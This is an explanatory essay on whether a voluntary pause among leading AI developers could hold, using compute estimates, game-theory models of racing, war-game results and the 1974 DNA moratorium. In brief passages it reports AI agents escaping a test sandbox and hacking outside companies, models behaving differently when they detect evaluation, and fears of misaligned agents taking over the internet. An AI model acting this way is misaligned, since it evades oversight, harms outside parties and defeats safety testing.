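# Why a voluntary pause among leading AI developers might fail, and who would gain power from it

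## What a pause agreement would be, and why it might fail

A pause agreement is a proposed deal among the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Each would stop training more capable models, and stop the research that leads to them, until someone has solved alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. No such deal exists, but interest in one grew during 2026 as AI systems took over part of the work of building their successors.

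Sceptics claim that the leading AI companies would never reach a pause agreement, or would not keep it. They also claim that if the companies did keep it, the lead in AI would pass to somebody outside the agreement, perhaps a government, a large corporation or a wealthy individual working in secret, and a very few people would then control the most capable AI.

### Who would have to stop, and what they would stop doing

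A frontier developer is a company or state project that trains models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Five American companies or company divisions have the most computing power for this work: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; Meta Superintelligence Labs; and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. The estimates below come from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Epoch AI measures computing power in units of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

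| Developer | Chips in use, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90% range | Whose chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rents nearly all |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Mostly its parent company's |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rents nearly all |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Mostly its parent company's |
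| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Mostly its own |

These figures are a year old, and the fleets have been growing fast. Ranking by model quality also changes the order. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 on its combined index and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 57. Those two companies held the top five places. Google's best model scored 50, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46.

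A new model starts as a large set of numbers with no useful pattern in them. Thousands of chips adjust the numbers until the model predicts its training data well, and further training refines it for particular tasks, such as programming. Gains increasingly come from this further training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. That article covers the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Inside Privacy's summary of the same survey attributes progress to more computing power (compute), better algorithms, and larger and better datasets. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 arithmetic operations in 2025.

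Researchers find better algorithms by running many experiments. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to such experiments rather than to the final training of models. A ban on giant training runs would therefore miss most of the activity that a pause is meant to stop.

AI now does some of this work. Tom's Hardware reported, from Anthropic's figures, that Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company adds to its software, up from a few percent before February 2025. Writing code is only one part of research, so the number overstates how much of the job AI does. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. This is called recursive self-improvement. A pause would have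 to cover research done by AI as well as research done by people.

### Four arrangements that share a name

People use "pause" for several different things, and evidence about one of them often turns up in arguments about another.

A single company can pause without anyone's consent and resume whenever it likes. OpenAI did this in the summer of 2026, after its AI agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the company paused its own model training in response. Its rivals were free to continue training.

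A compact is an agreement among developers that no law compels them to join or keep. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes how one might work. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain research, and other developers pause related work once notified. They analyse the capability, put precautions in place, and resume only after reaching set safety thresholds. The simplest of the proposal's four versions is entirely voluntary and relies on public pressure. In June 2026, Anthropic's position was that it would back a pause if several well-resourced developers in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). The voluntary accord that six AI companies signed with President Trump in September is also a compact, but it covers internal controls, audits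 and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

A legally required pause binds even developers who would not agree to one. Senator Bernie Sanders has pushed for such a pause in the United States, which would make the most advanced AI illegal. But a national law stops only the developers within that country's reach.

Pacing means slowing capability progress without stopping it. Amodei, who made the term prominent, wrote that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. One company could pace itself, or an agreement or a law could set the speed for all companies.

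Pacing AI development is very different in practice from pausing it. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". It gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and it is possible to build it safely. Only the first bears on whether a pause would work. The other two are reasons not to want one, and someone who thinks alignment is further off than Amodei does could reject both and still share his worry about China.

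### When would the pause end?

A pause "until alignment is solved" would have no defined end, because there is no agreed test of alignment that a model, or a method for training models, could pass.

Some models can now tell an evaluation from ordinary use and behave differently when tested, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. A good score could therefore come from an aligned model or from one that behaves well only when it detects a test. A comment on the same survey, also carried by AAP, described the world's risk management frameworks as "still immature", with few quantitative benchmarks and significant gaps in the evidence.

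During a full pause, researchers could work only on models that already exist, while the danger lies mostly in the more capable ones that would follow. Amodei made a similar argument against the pause proposals of 2023. He wrote that studying the alignment of the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks today's models are good enough subjects, "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He may be right, but a method that works on them could still fail on their successors, and nobody could check without training those successors.

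A pause agreement must also settle who decides when to slow down and when to resume. OpenAI and Anthropic are sharing data on how fast their models improve, but they disagree on how to measure it and on when to slow down, according to Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026). Speed of improvement should be easier to measure than safety, on which opinions differ more widely. Amodei believes that with the right choices developers can make the risks "very small". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows the industry closely, considers even the best practice Anthropic aims for "still woefully inadequate" (Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). If both men sat on the panel that ends the pause, they would probably choose dates years apart.

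This vagueness threatens the agreement because a company that wants to resume can announce that it judges the condition to have been met, without breaking its word. The other companies have no agreed standard for disputing that judgement. A company with a promising design it has yet to use would have a strong incentive to reach it.

A pause could have a less demanding end condition than solving alignment. Anthropic wrote in June that the world should have the option to slow or pause so that alignment research can "keep up", a phrase Scientific American quoted. *Coordinated Pausing* sets still narrower thresholds, based on particular dangerous capabilities. A fixed term of, say, one year would remove the dispute over when to resume, but the pause would end even if no one had learned how to align the next model.

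### The argument that it would fail

Set out in steps, the sceptical argument has five premises:

1. Stopping costs each party revenue and position.
2. Outsiders find it hard to see whether a party is complying.
3. Nobody can punish a party that breaks the agreement.
4. Some capable actors never join.
5. Those actors can catch up while the others stand still.

If developers lose a lot by stopping, and cheating is hard to detect and goes unpunished, one of them will eventually cheat and the agreement will break down. If they all comply, capable actors outside the agreement will keep working and take the lead, provided they can catch up during the pause. People who make this argument usually leave out that condition. An outsider that starts far enough behind, or lacks the chips, could work through the whole pause and still be behind when it ends.

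The sums behind the first premise are large. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and the company agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent data centre capacity from SpaceXAI. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the US stock market depends on AI. Dave Karpf, a scholar of media and politics, described the situation as "an outright race to win market share and attract investor cash" (Karpf, 2026, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*).

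Companies could keep selling their existing models during a pause, so the loss would fall on growth and on the investors who paid for that growth. The loss would be much smaller if rivals stopped too, which is why Axios and many others describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting, whatever the other does.

Compliance with a pause would be hard to verify because the same chips can do both permitted and forbidden work. In 2025, OpenAI used roughly half its compute for research and half to serve about a billion users. During a pause, a company would keep serving users, and it could move some of that compute to research without building anything new. Amodei in effect concedes this in his plan, which calls for embedded evaluators, outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access to a company. He describes them as the key step for verifying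 any commitment to pace.

He compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties (Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). This is a good objection, and it applies more strongly to a pause than to pacing because companies would be more tempted to break a complete halt. An evaluator inside a company can report a breach, but under a voluntary agreement the consequence is bad publicity rather than a government penalty.

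China is the usual example of a party that would never join a pause. When the heads of the largest American developers endorsed a slower pace in September, Berkowitz (2026) remarked in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that nobody in China was doing the same. Amodei treats the American lead over China as the limit on how far democracies can slow down. Some American companies may also stay out. Epoch AI calculated that the five big developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and its analysts did not know how large the in-house AI efforts at Microsoft and Amazon were.

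This large capacity outside any likely agreement is less of a threat than it looks, because many owners share it and much of it runs recommendation systems for social media and advertising or serves cloud customers. Whether its users could catch up is also disputed. Axios wrote in the summer that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were closing the gap. Artificial Analysis found in October that the best of them trailed the leading model by 12 points on its index, compared with 3 points on the previous version. The firm had changed the tests between versions, so some of the increase reflects harder questions.

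### The case that it could hold

The opposing argument is that a pause would involve few parties. There are only five developers to bring together, and two of them lead the rankings. Few companies own the chips, too. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use, so their suppliers could in principle cut off either one if it broke the agreement. That would be the kind of penalty Karpf finds missing, but it would be awkward to administer because Google rents chips to its competitors while training its own models.

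The share of computing capacity outside an agreement may also shrink. In a deliberately simple illustration, Epoch AI supposed that the top two developers together hold 20% of world compute and quadruple their fleets each year while the world total triples. They would then hold about 80% within five years. An agreement between them at that point would leave much less compute outside it than one signed today, and would give the two companies a great deal of power.

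Supporters also cite statements from people in the industry. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the entire internet. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX and the chair of Google DeepMind endorsed his call within hours. According to its website, 1,386 employees of frontier companies have signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down. If the people in charge believe that racing could ruin them along with everyone else, breaking an agreement looks less attractive to them, which somewhat weakens the premise about cost.

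How much these endorsements matter depends on whether they are sincere. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their words were a bid to capture the regulators. The employees who signed the statement agree about the danger, but they also write that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. All of these endorsements were for pacing, so they are weak evidence of support for a full stop.

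The last point in favour is that outsiders can trace chips. Epoch AI estimates who uses them from power capacity, financial filings, analysts' estimates and its own study of large data centres. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates who owns them, including Chinese customers. If a research group can do this from outside, inspectors with legal powers could do better. The estimates are still imprecise. The range for Google DeepMind spans about 1.5 million chips, which is more than the central estimate for Anthropic's total use. Counting chips also does not show what they are computing, so tracing would help more in finding a secret new data centre than in catching a signatory cheating inside a known one.

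Several kinds of evidence help test these premises. Formal models of a race, and the safety promises that AI companies later rewrote, help show what a developer would lose by stopping. The calls to halt research in 1974 and 2023 show what happens when nobody can enforce a halt. Antitrust law, the White House accord and a draft treaty help in judging who could check compliance and punish a breach. Secret programmes under earlier bans help show how much a determined party can hide and who stays out. Estimates of the leaders' margin over their rivals, and of the resources that governments and other companies could bring, help in judging whether outsiders would catch up and which of them would gain.

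## What models of a race say about keeping an agreement

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. It can be used to put numbers on the premises about cost, detection and punishment. Doing so shows which assumptions an argument relies on, and how much an assumption has to change before the conclusion changes. It cannot prove that a pause would fail, because the numbers are invented.

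### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two AI companies must each decide whether to pause or race, and neither can see the other's decision. The table gives the value of each outcome to one company, and the same values apply to its rival.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 5 | 1 |

If its rival pauses, a company gets a payoff of 5 by racing and 3 by pausing. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. Racing is better either way, so game theorists call pausing a dominated strategy. Both companies therefore race and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had paused. Promises made beforehand do not help, because they do not change these payoffs.

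But companies decide repeatedly. They could review a pause every month, and a company that catches its rival cheating can start racing again. Suppose each company pauses as long as the other does, and races forever after the first breach. Cheating then brings a gain of 2 in the first period (5 instead of 3) and a loss of 2 in every later period (1 instead of 3). Whether the pause holds depends on how much weight a company puts on the next period. A weight of 0.9 means a payoff next period counts for 90% of the same payoff today. The weight must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5, which is not a demanding condition.

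A pause is harder to sustain when cheating is hard to notice. If the rival notices a breach only after k periods, the cheating developer gets a payoff of 5 in each of them, and the pause holds only if the weight developers put on the next period's payoff, raised to the power k, is at least 0.5. That weight must be at least about 0.84 for a delay of four periods and about 0.94 for a delay of twelve.

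A pause is even harder to sustain if one company can win the race outright. Suppose that in each period of cheating, the cheat has a 20% chance of reaching a capability its rival can never answer, after which it collects 5 in every period. The rival can punish the cheat only if the cheat has not already won, which has the same effect as multiplying the weight by 0.8. Without this risk, a company with a weight of 0.95 would keep to the pause even if its rival needed 13 periods to notice a breach. With it, the effective weight falls to 0.76, and the rival has to notice within two periods. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) made a related point in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, that very rapid progress would make the race more like a game that companies play only once.

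A pause with a fixed end date has a similar weakness. If every developer will resume racing in January anyway, the threat to resume does little to deter cheating in December.

### When racing endangers the racer

So far, racing has carried no danger for the company that does it. Suppose instead that whenever either company races, there is a 20% chance of a disaster that leaves both with a payoff of −10 in place of whatever they would have gained. The expected payoff from racing alone is then 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2. The same calculation gives the other entries.

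| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 3 | −2 |
| Company races | 2 | −1.2 |

A company whose rival pauses now does better to pause as well. If the rival races, however, it still does better to race, because it bears the danger in any case and might as well compete for the prize. There are two equilibria, that is, outcomes from which neither company gains by changing course alone: both pause, or both race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt the others. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, has this structure, under the name of a trust dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also rejects the prisoner's dilemma, arguing that racing sacrifices safety and makes opponents more likely to race. (AGI, artificial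 general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.)

Which game the companies are playing depends on how dangerous they think racing is. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum essay by a philosophy teacher, has sliders that let readers enter their own probability of doom. In the table above, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt at a 13% chance of disaster. A chief executive who puts the chance at 5% values racing alone at 4.25 and is still in a prisoner's dilemma, even if the rival is in a stag hunt. A second racer might also add to the danger. If the chance of disaster rose from 20% with one racer to more than about 27% with two, a company would do better to pause even while its rival raced.

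Players in the bad equilibrium can expect to lose by racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which they race anyway because they expect to lose more by coming second. The −1.2 and −2 in the table have the same pattern. The paper concludes that voluntary pause agreements are unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs. That is right for a prisoner's dilemma, but in a stag hunt an agreement can work without changing the payoffs if it changes what each company expects the other to do.

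Askell and colleagues, who were all at OpenAI at the time, give a general rule that a company should cooperate if doing so has a higher expected value than defecting, given how likely it thinks the other side is to cooperate. With the stag hunt numbers, a company should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to pause. With the original prisoner's dilemma numbers, it should not pause even if it is certain that its rival will.

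From this rule Askell and colleagues derive five conditions that favour cooperation:

- each party expects the others to cooperate;
- cooperating together brings a large gain;
- cooperating alone costs little;
- exploiting a cooperative rival gains little;
- defecting together costs everyone a lot.

A pause does badly on the third and fourth factors. Askell and colleagues had in mind companies cooperating by investing an acceptable amount in safety, security and testing, and they stressed that the companies would still compete in research. A company that spends more than its rival on testing loses some time, but one that pauses alone falls behind by all the progress its rival makes during the pause.

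The gap between the competitors also matters. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either pause work on superintelligence or race at a 15% risk of catastrophe. Both race if they think losing control would do little harm, and both pause if they think the harm would be great enough. In between, the result may be a trust game or a lopsided outcome the paper calls subversion, where the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it, as in the sceptics' second claim.

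Racing is most tempting when two competitors are almost level, as Anthropic and OpenAI were on Artificial Analysis's index in October. Roussel and colleagues believe the perceived harm from losing control is rising, and they cite expert statements and opinion polls. Two of the seven researchers also work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The paper's model depends on the perceptions of whoever decides for each state, and polls are weak evidence of those perceptions.

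### Trading safety for speed

A company can also cheat by cutting its precautions a little at a time. According to Roussel and colleagues, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented the earliest formal model of this. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

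Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster.

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety slightly raises its chance of winning by the size of the reduction divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But with n teams, it would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases the reduction only adds danger. The gain and loss balance at a safety level of s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if that figure exceeds 1. Safety therefore falls with more teams, more enmity, or a smaller μ, which makes capability matter less and reductions in safety matter more.

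Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases in which teams know their own capability or everybody's. For μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams to the race generally increases the danger, but it can reduce it when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Surprisingly, knowing rivals' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. When all capabilities are public, the leading team takes only as much care as its lead over the second team allows, and none if the two are level.

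The model contains no agreement and no second round, so it cannot show whether a pause would hold. It does show how strong the incentives are that an agreement would have to overcome. To reduce the number of competitors, Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging groups to merge. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result with firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share of the total goes to speed and the risk of doom rises. Above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues list consolidation among the policies that could help in some circumstances. Having fewer developers would make a race safer in both models, but it would also leave fewer groups in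 control of the most capable AI.

### Hidden progress and a shrinking response time

Two papers from the autumn of 2026 come closer to the agreements now under discussion. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a full stop to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate whatever they do. While the more capable firm's capability exceeds safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

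The result depends on the level of risk. At low risk, racing is an equilibrium and neither firm will keep to the pace of safety for ever. At high risk, keeping to that pace is an equilibrium and a permanent all-out race is not. At intermediate risk, either can happen, and a firm cannot bring about the better outcome by slowing down alone. In one worked example, a leader faces a rival that will never slow down. The leader earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit if it races from the start, and 0.3396 if it slows until the rival catches up and then races. This small difference is enough to make it race from the start.

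In this model, whether firms keep a pause "until alignment is solved" depends most on how far safety is behind capabilities when the pause starts. Capabilities that are already ahead of safety stay dangerous during the pause, and waiting means giving up growth. Firms that are level with each other will stop until safety catches up if it is not too far behind, but they race if it is far behind, because the wait is too long to be worth it. A pause that starts late may therefore be harder to keep than one that starts early, even though the danger is greater.

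Fudenberg and Koh then let firms hide new models until they deploy them, so a firm can race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds. When risk is moderate, pacing survives only if the delay before the rival finds out is short enough. When risk is high, it survives any delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay by revealing internal progress. In their earlier *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk of disaster want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. When the firms can observe each other only imperfectly, the result is a war of attrition, in which each holds out in the hope that the other will give in first.

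When firms have an agreement and can respond to a breach, observation deters cheating. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of rivals is dangerous, but the teams in their model choose once and cannot respond to what the others do, so learning that a rival is close only gives a team a reason to cut more corners. An evaluator might get most of the benefit of observation by telling the other parties whether a company is complying, without telling them how capable its models are.

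Monitoring costs money, and its value may fall over time. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Gan models a pause between two countries. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if they race. A country that advances without the other ever responding gets 3.2, while one that waits as the other advances gets 0.6. A country caught cheating in time gets only the race payoff of 1.0. Once the chance of timely detection reaches about 32%, cheating is no better than complying, because its expected payoff is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or roughly 2.5.

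In Gan's example, a secret advance at the start of the pause takes 12 months to reach the other country's frozen frontier. But both countries keep adding chips while they comply, so a later breach succeeds faster. A breach begun in month 12 of the pause would take 8.6 months, and one begun in month 24 would take 5.7. Inspectors therefore have to work increasingly hard to catch a breach in time. After month 18.9, monitoring costs more than the countries gain by cooperating. Halving the price of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it rules the agreement out from the start.

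These dates are illustrations, not forecasts, because Gan had no evidence on which to base the national payoffs. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, and it suggests that an agreement will become harder to keep if it lets companies continue building data centres. Even at the 32% threshold for deterrence, a country that cheats anyway has a 68% chance of success.

### People playing the race

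Real people may not reason like the players in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved a player forward one step. Unsafe development moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately, but it also added to their private risk of a setback if they won or tied. After the first five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The maximum risk of a setback was 10% in one group, 60% in another and 90% in a third.

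In the planned tests, players at 60% risk chose unsafe development about as often as players at 90%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In a follow-up analysis of 338 participants, people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had just done so. Those who were behind also tended to take more risks, although that result was weaker. Fernández Domingos and Han did not plan these comparisons in advance, and an unsafe player in their game endangered only himself, whereas an AI disaster could hit everyone. Still, copying the rival's last move is roughly what the repeated prisoner's dilemma requires, and it can sustain either a pause or a race once both sides have started one.

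Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise about the development of AI, provides richer but less controlled evidence. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw on 43 games that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players. Four teams usually represent the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. In each turn, which stands for two years, every team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among projects. Teams make these choices before seeing what the others have done, and may keep them secret. A facilitator then decides the outcomes.

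Teams rarely agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. When they did, the facilitator could ask each team in private whether it would comply. If the teams had put effort into verification, the facilitator first made cheating harder. Usually at least one team with substantial research resources cheated. Secret research was also common. For example, a team playing Microsoft signed a treaty against advancing capabilities before the safety work was complete, but kept advancing them anyway. No team ever delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of safety concerns, although facilitators offered that choice in almost every game. Many players knew the risks well, and at least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to.

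The 43 games support the sceptics, but less strongly than their number suggests. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game, judged the players' moves and interpreted the results, and they acknowledge that they may have steered the stories. They had written records for only 17 games. The players came largely from circles already interested in AI risk, and none had a real company or country to lose. The game also has a last turn, after which nobody can punish cheating. By the logic of the prisoner's dilemma, we would expect defection at that point even among people who could have kept an agreement for years. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the best chance lies in trust built over years, followed by treaties with rigorous verification.

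### Could a few chief executives simply agree?

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, a forum essay, claims that pausing is a dominated strategy for any rational actor, however dangerous that actor thinks superintelligence is. It argues partly that cooperation in a repeated game needs some chance that the game will last for ever, while the race to superintelligence will end when somebody wins. This misstates the condition, because a game with a 5% chance of ending in each period is certain to end eventually, yet an otherwise patient company would still give the next period a weight of 0.95, far above the required 0.5. The essay makes a stronger point when it notes that the race would not end at random, since a company could cheat and end it by winning. With the 20% chance of a knockout used earlier, a pause is still possible, but rivals have only two periods in which to notice the cheating.

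The essay also argues that nobody can estimate the chance of secret cheating, so an actor should choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the gap between what it gets and what it could have got. In the original prisoner's dilemma, a company's largest regret is 2 if it pauses and 0 if it races, so by this rule it should race. With a 20% chance of disaster, the largest regret is 0.8 for pausing and 1 for racing, so it should pause. The margin is thin, because racing becomes the better choice again once the chance of disaster drops below about 19%. Even so, pausing is not dominated "regardless of how dangerous" superintelligence is. A commenter on *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* gave the underlying reason, which is that the defector also loses if AI escapes everyone's control. The essay's author granted that the prize would then be a lottery, but replied that rivals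 still could not tell safety research from cheating.

The view at the other extreme is that a few people could solve the whole problem by talking to each other. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei run or chair four of the five big developers, and all four have said that AI is extremely dangerous. On this view, nobody would prevent them from stopping if they decided to. Talking would work if they are in a stag hunt, where each wants to pause if the others will, but it would achieve nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would promise to pause and then race.

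A pause is harder to keep when more developers are involved. If a single racer is enough to spoil it, a company needs to be 44% sure that all four other developers will comply. If it judges each one separately, it needs to think each is about 82% likely to comply. Chief executives may also have limited freedom to pause, since most depend on investors or a parent company that expects progress. A board that wants growth could replace a chief executive who stops.

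The signatory who believes least in the danger poses the greatest risk to the agreement. A chief executive who puts the chance of disaster at 5% can sign and still expect to gain by cheating, unless the others would notice quickly. The forum essay similarly objects that a pause rewards the most reckless defectors. If such a company cheated and won the race, the developer least worried about the danger would control the most capable AI.

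## Two public calls to stop research, in 1974 and 2023

The payoffs in those models are invented, so it helps to look at how people have responded to real requests to stop. Biologists stopped certain genetic experiments for about seven months after a request in 1974, but AI companies carried on after they received one in 2023.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to put such molecules into bacteria, which then copied them. They usually used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut and can pass genes to other bacteria. Nobody knew whether a bacterium carrying, say, genes from a tumour virus could escape from a laboratory and spread.

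The biochemist Paul Berg was working with DNA from such a virus when a colleague, Robert Pollack, warned him of this danger. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg paused the work because he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe. In 1973 other researchers gave *E. coli* new genes for resistance to an antibiotic. Several scientists then asked the National Academy of Sciences to act, and its president consulted Berg.

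Berg and ten colleagues replied with a letter in the journal *Science* on 26 July 1974. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), they asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

- using plasmids, small loops of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria, to give bacteria resistance to antibiotics or an ability to make toxins that they did not already have;
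- joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids, or to other DNA that copies itself.

They asked scientists only to think carefully before linking other animal DNA to bacterial DNA, and the rest of the field could continue. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

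The deferral was to last until scientists had "better evaluated" the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading, a condition about as vague as "until alignment is solved". But because a meeting was planned, a known group of people would decide within months what to do next.

Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine calls the moratorium "universally observed". Its account is favorable to Berg, and nobody was inspecting laboratories, so the claim can only mean that no breach came to light.

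In February 1975 about 150 scientists met for four days at the Asilomar Conference Center in California, joined by lawyers and 16 journalists. The meeting's statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), identifies whether the pause should end as a main concern. The participants decided, though not unanimously, that research should go ahead under strict rules.

The NIH issued those rules in July 1976. They used two scales to match precautions to the type of experiment. Physical containment ranged from P1, ordinary good laboratory practice, through P3, which kept the whole laboratory under negative air pressure, to P4, which required airlocks, protective clothing and exit showers. Biological containment meant using bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. EK1 allowed the standard laboratory strain. EK2 required a weakened strain of which only about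 one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside, and EK3 required researchers to confirm this by feeding the bacteria to animals.

Legislators proposed laws during the 1970s, but none passed. The NIH still had leverage over researchers because it funded the vast majority of the research and could withhold the money. Within a few years, researchers found that the dangers were minimal, and the guidelines included a procedure for amending them as researchers learned more.

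### Why the biologists complied

The scientists gave up little by stopping. The moratorium covered two types of experiment in a young field, and a laboratory could work on something else for seven months. The techniques had no practical application yet, as the Asilomar statement noted, so there were no customers to lose. But in 1976 Herbert Boyer, one of the signers, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech, and investors would have had a stake in how scientists responded to a similar request a few years later.

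Those who offered to stop included the people with the most to gain from continuing. Only a few groups could do the work, and Boyer and Stanley Cohen, another signer, had carried out some of the leading experiments. Berg had already stopped his own. Laboratory staff would also be the first people in danger, which made the situation more like a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma.

Biologists would have found it hard to benefit from breaking the 1974 pause, because they earn credit by publishing, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have meant admitting to it. An AI company can sell a model without revealing how or when it did the research. The pause's near end date probably helped too, since a cheat could have gained only a few months' head start, although game theory suggests that a known end date invites cheating just before it.

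The 1974 moratorium is therefore good evidence that competitive researchers can keep a voluntary pause when it is short, narrow and requires little sacrifice, but weak evidence about companies that would each have billions of dollars at stake.

### What Asilomar left out

Some scientists thought the 1974 call to stop research was excessive. Berg and colleagues conceded that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. The later finding that the dangers were minimal supports the critics, although nobody could have been sure of the dangers in 1974.

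Other critics object that the agenda was too narrow. The hazards in the 1974 letter are all accidents, such as the spread of antibiotic resistance or cancer. Asilomar also dealt only with accidents, and set aside the use of the techniques to make weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Omitting these questions made it easier to agree on laboratory safety, but left them unanswered. Chinese and Western scientists were still arguing over the ethics of altering human genes when a researcher secretly edited human embryos in 2018.

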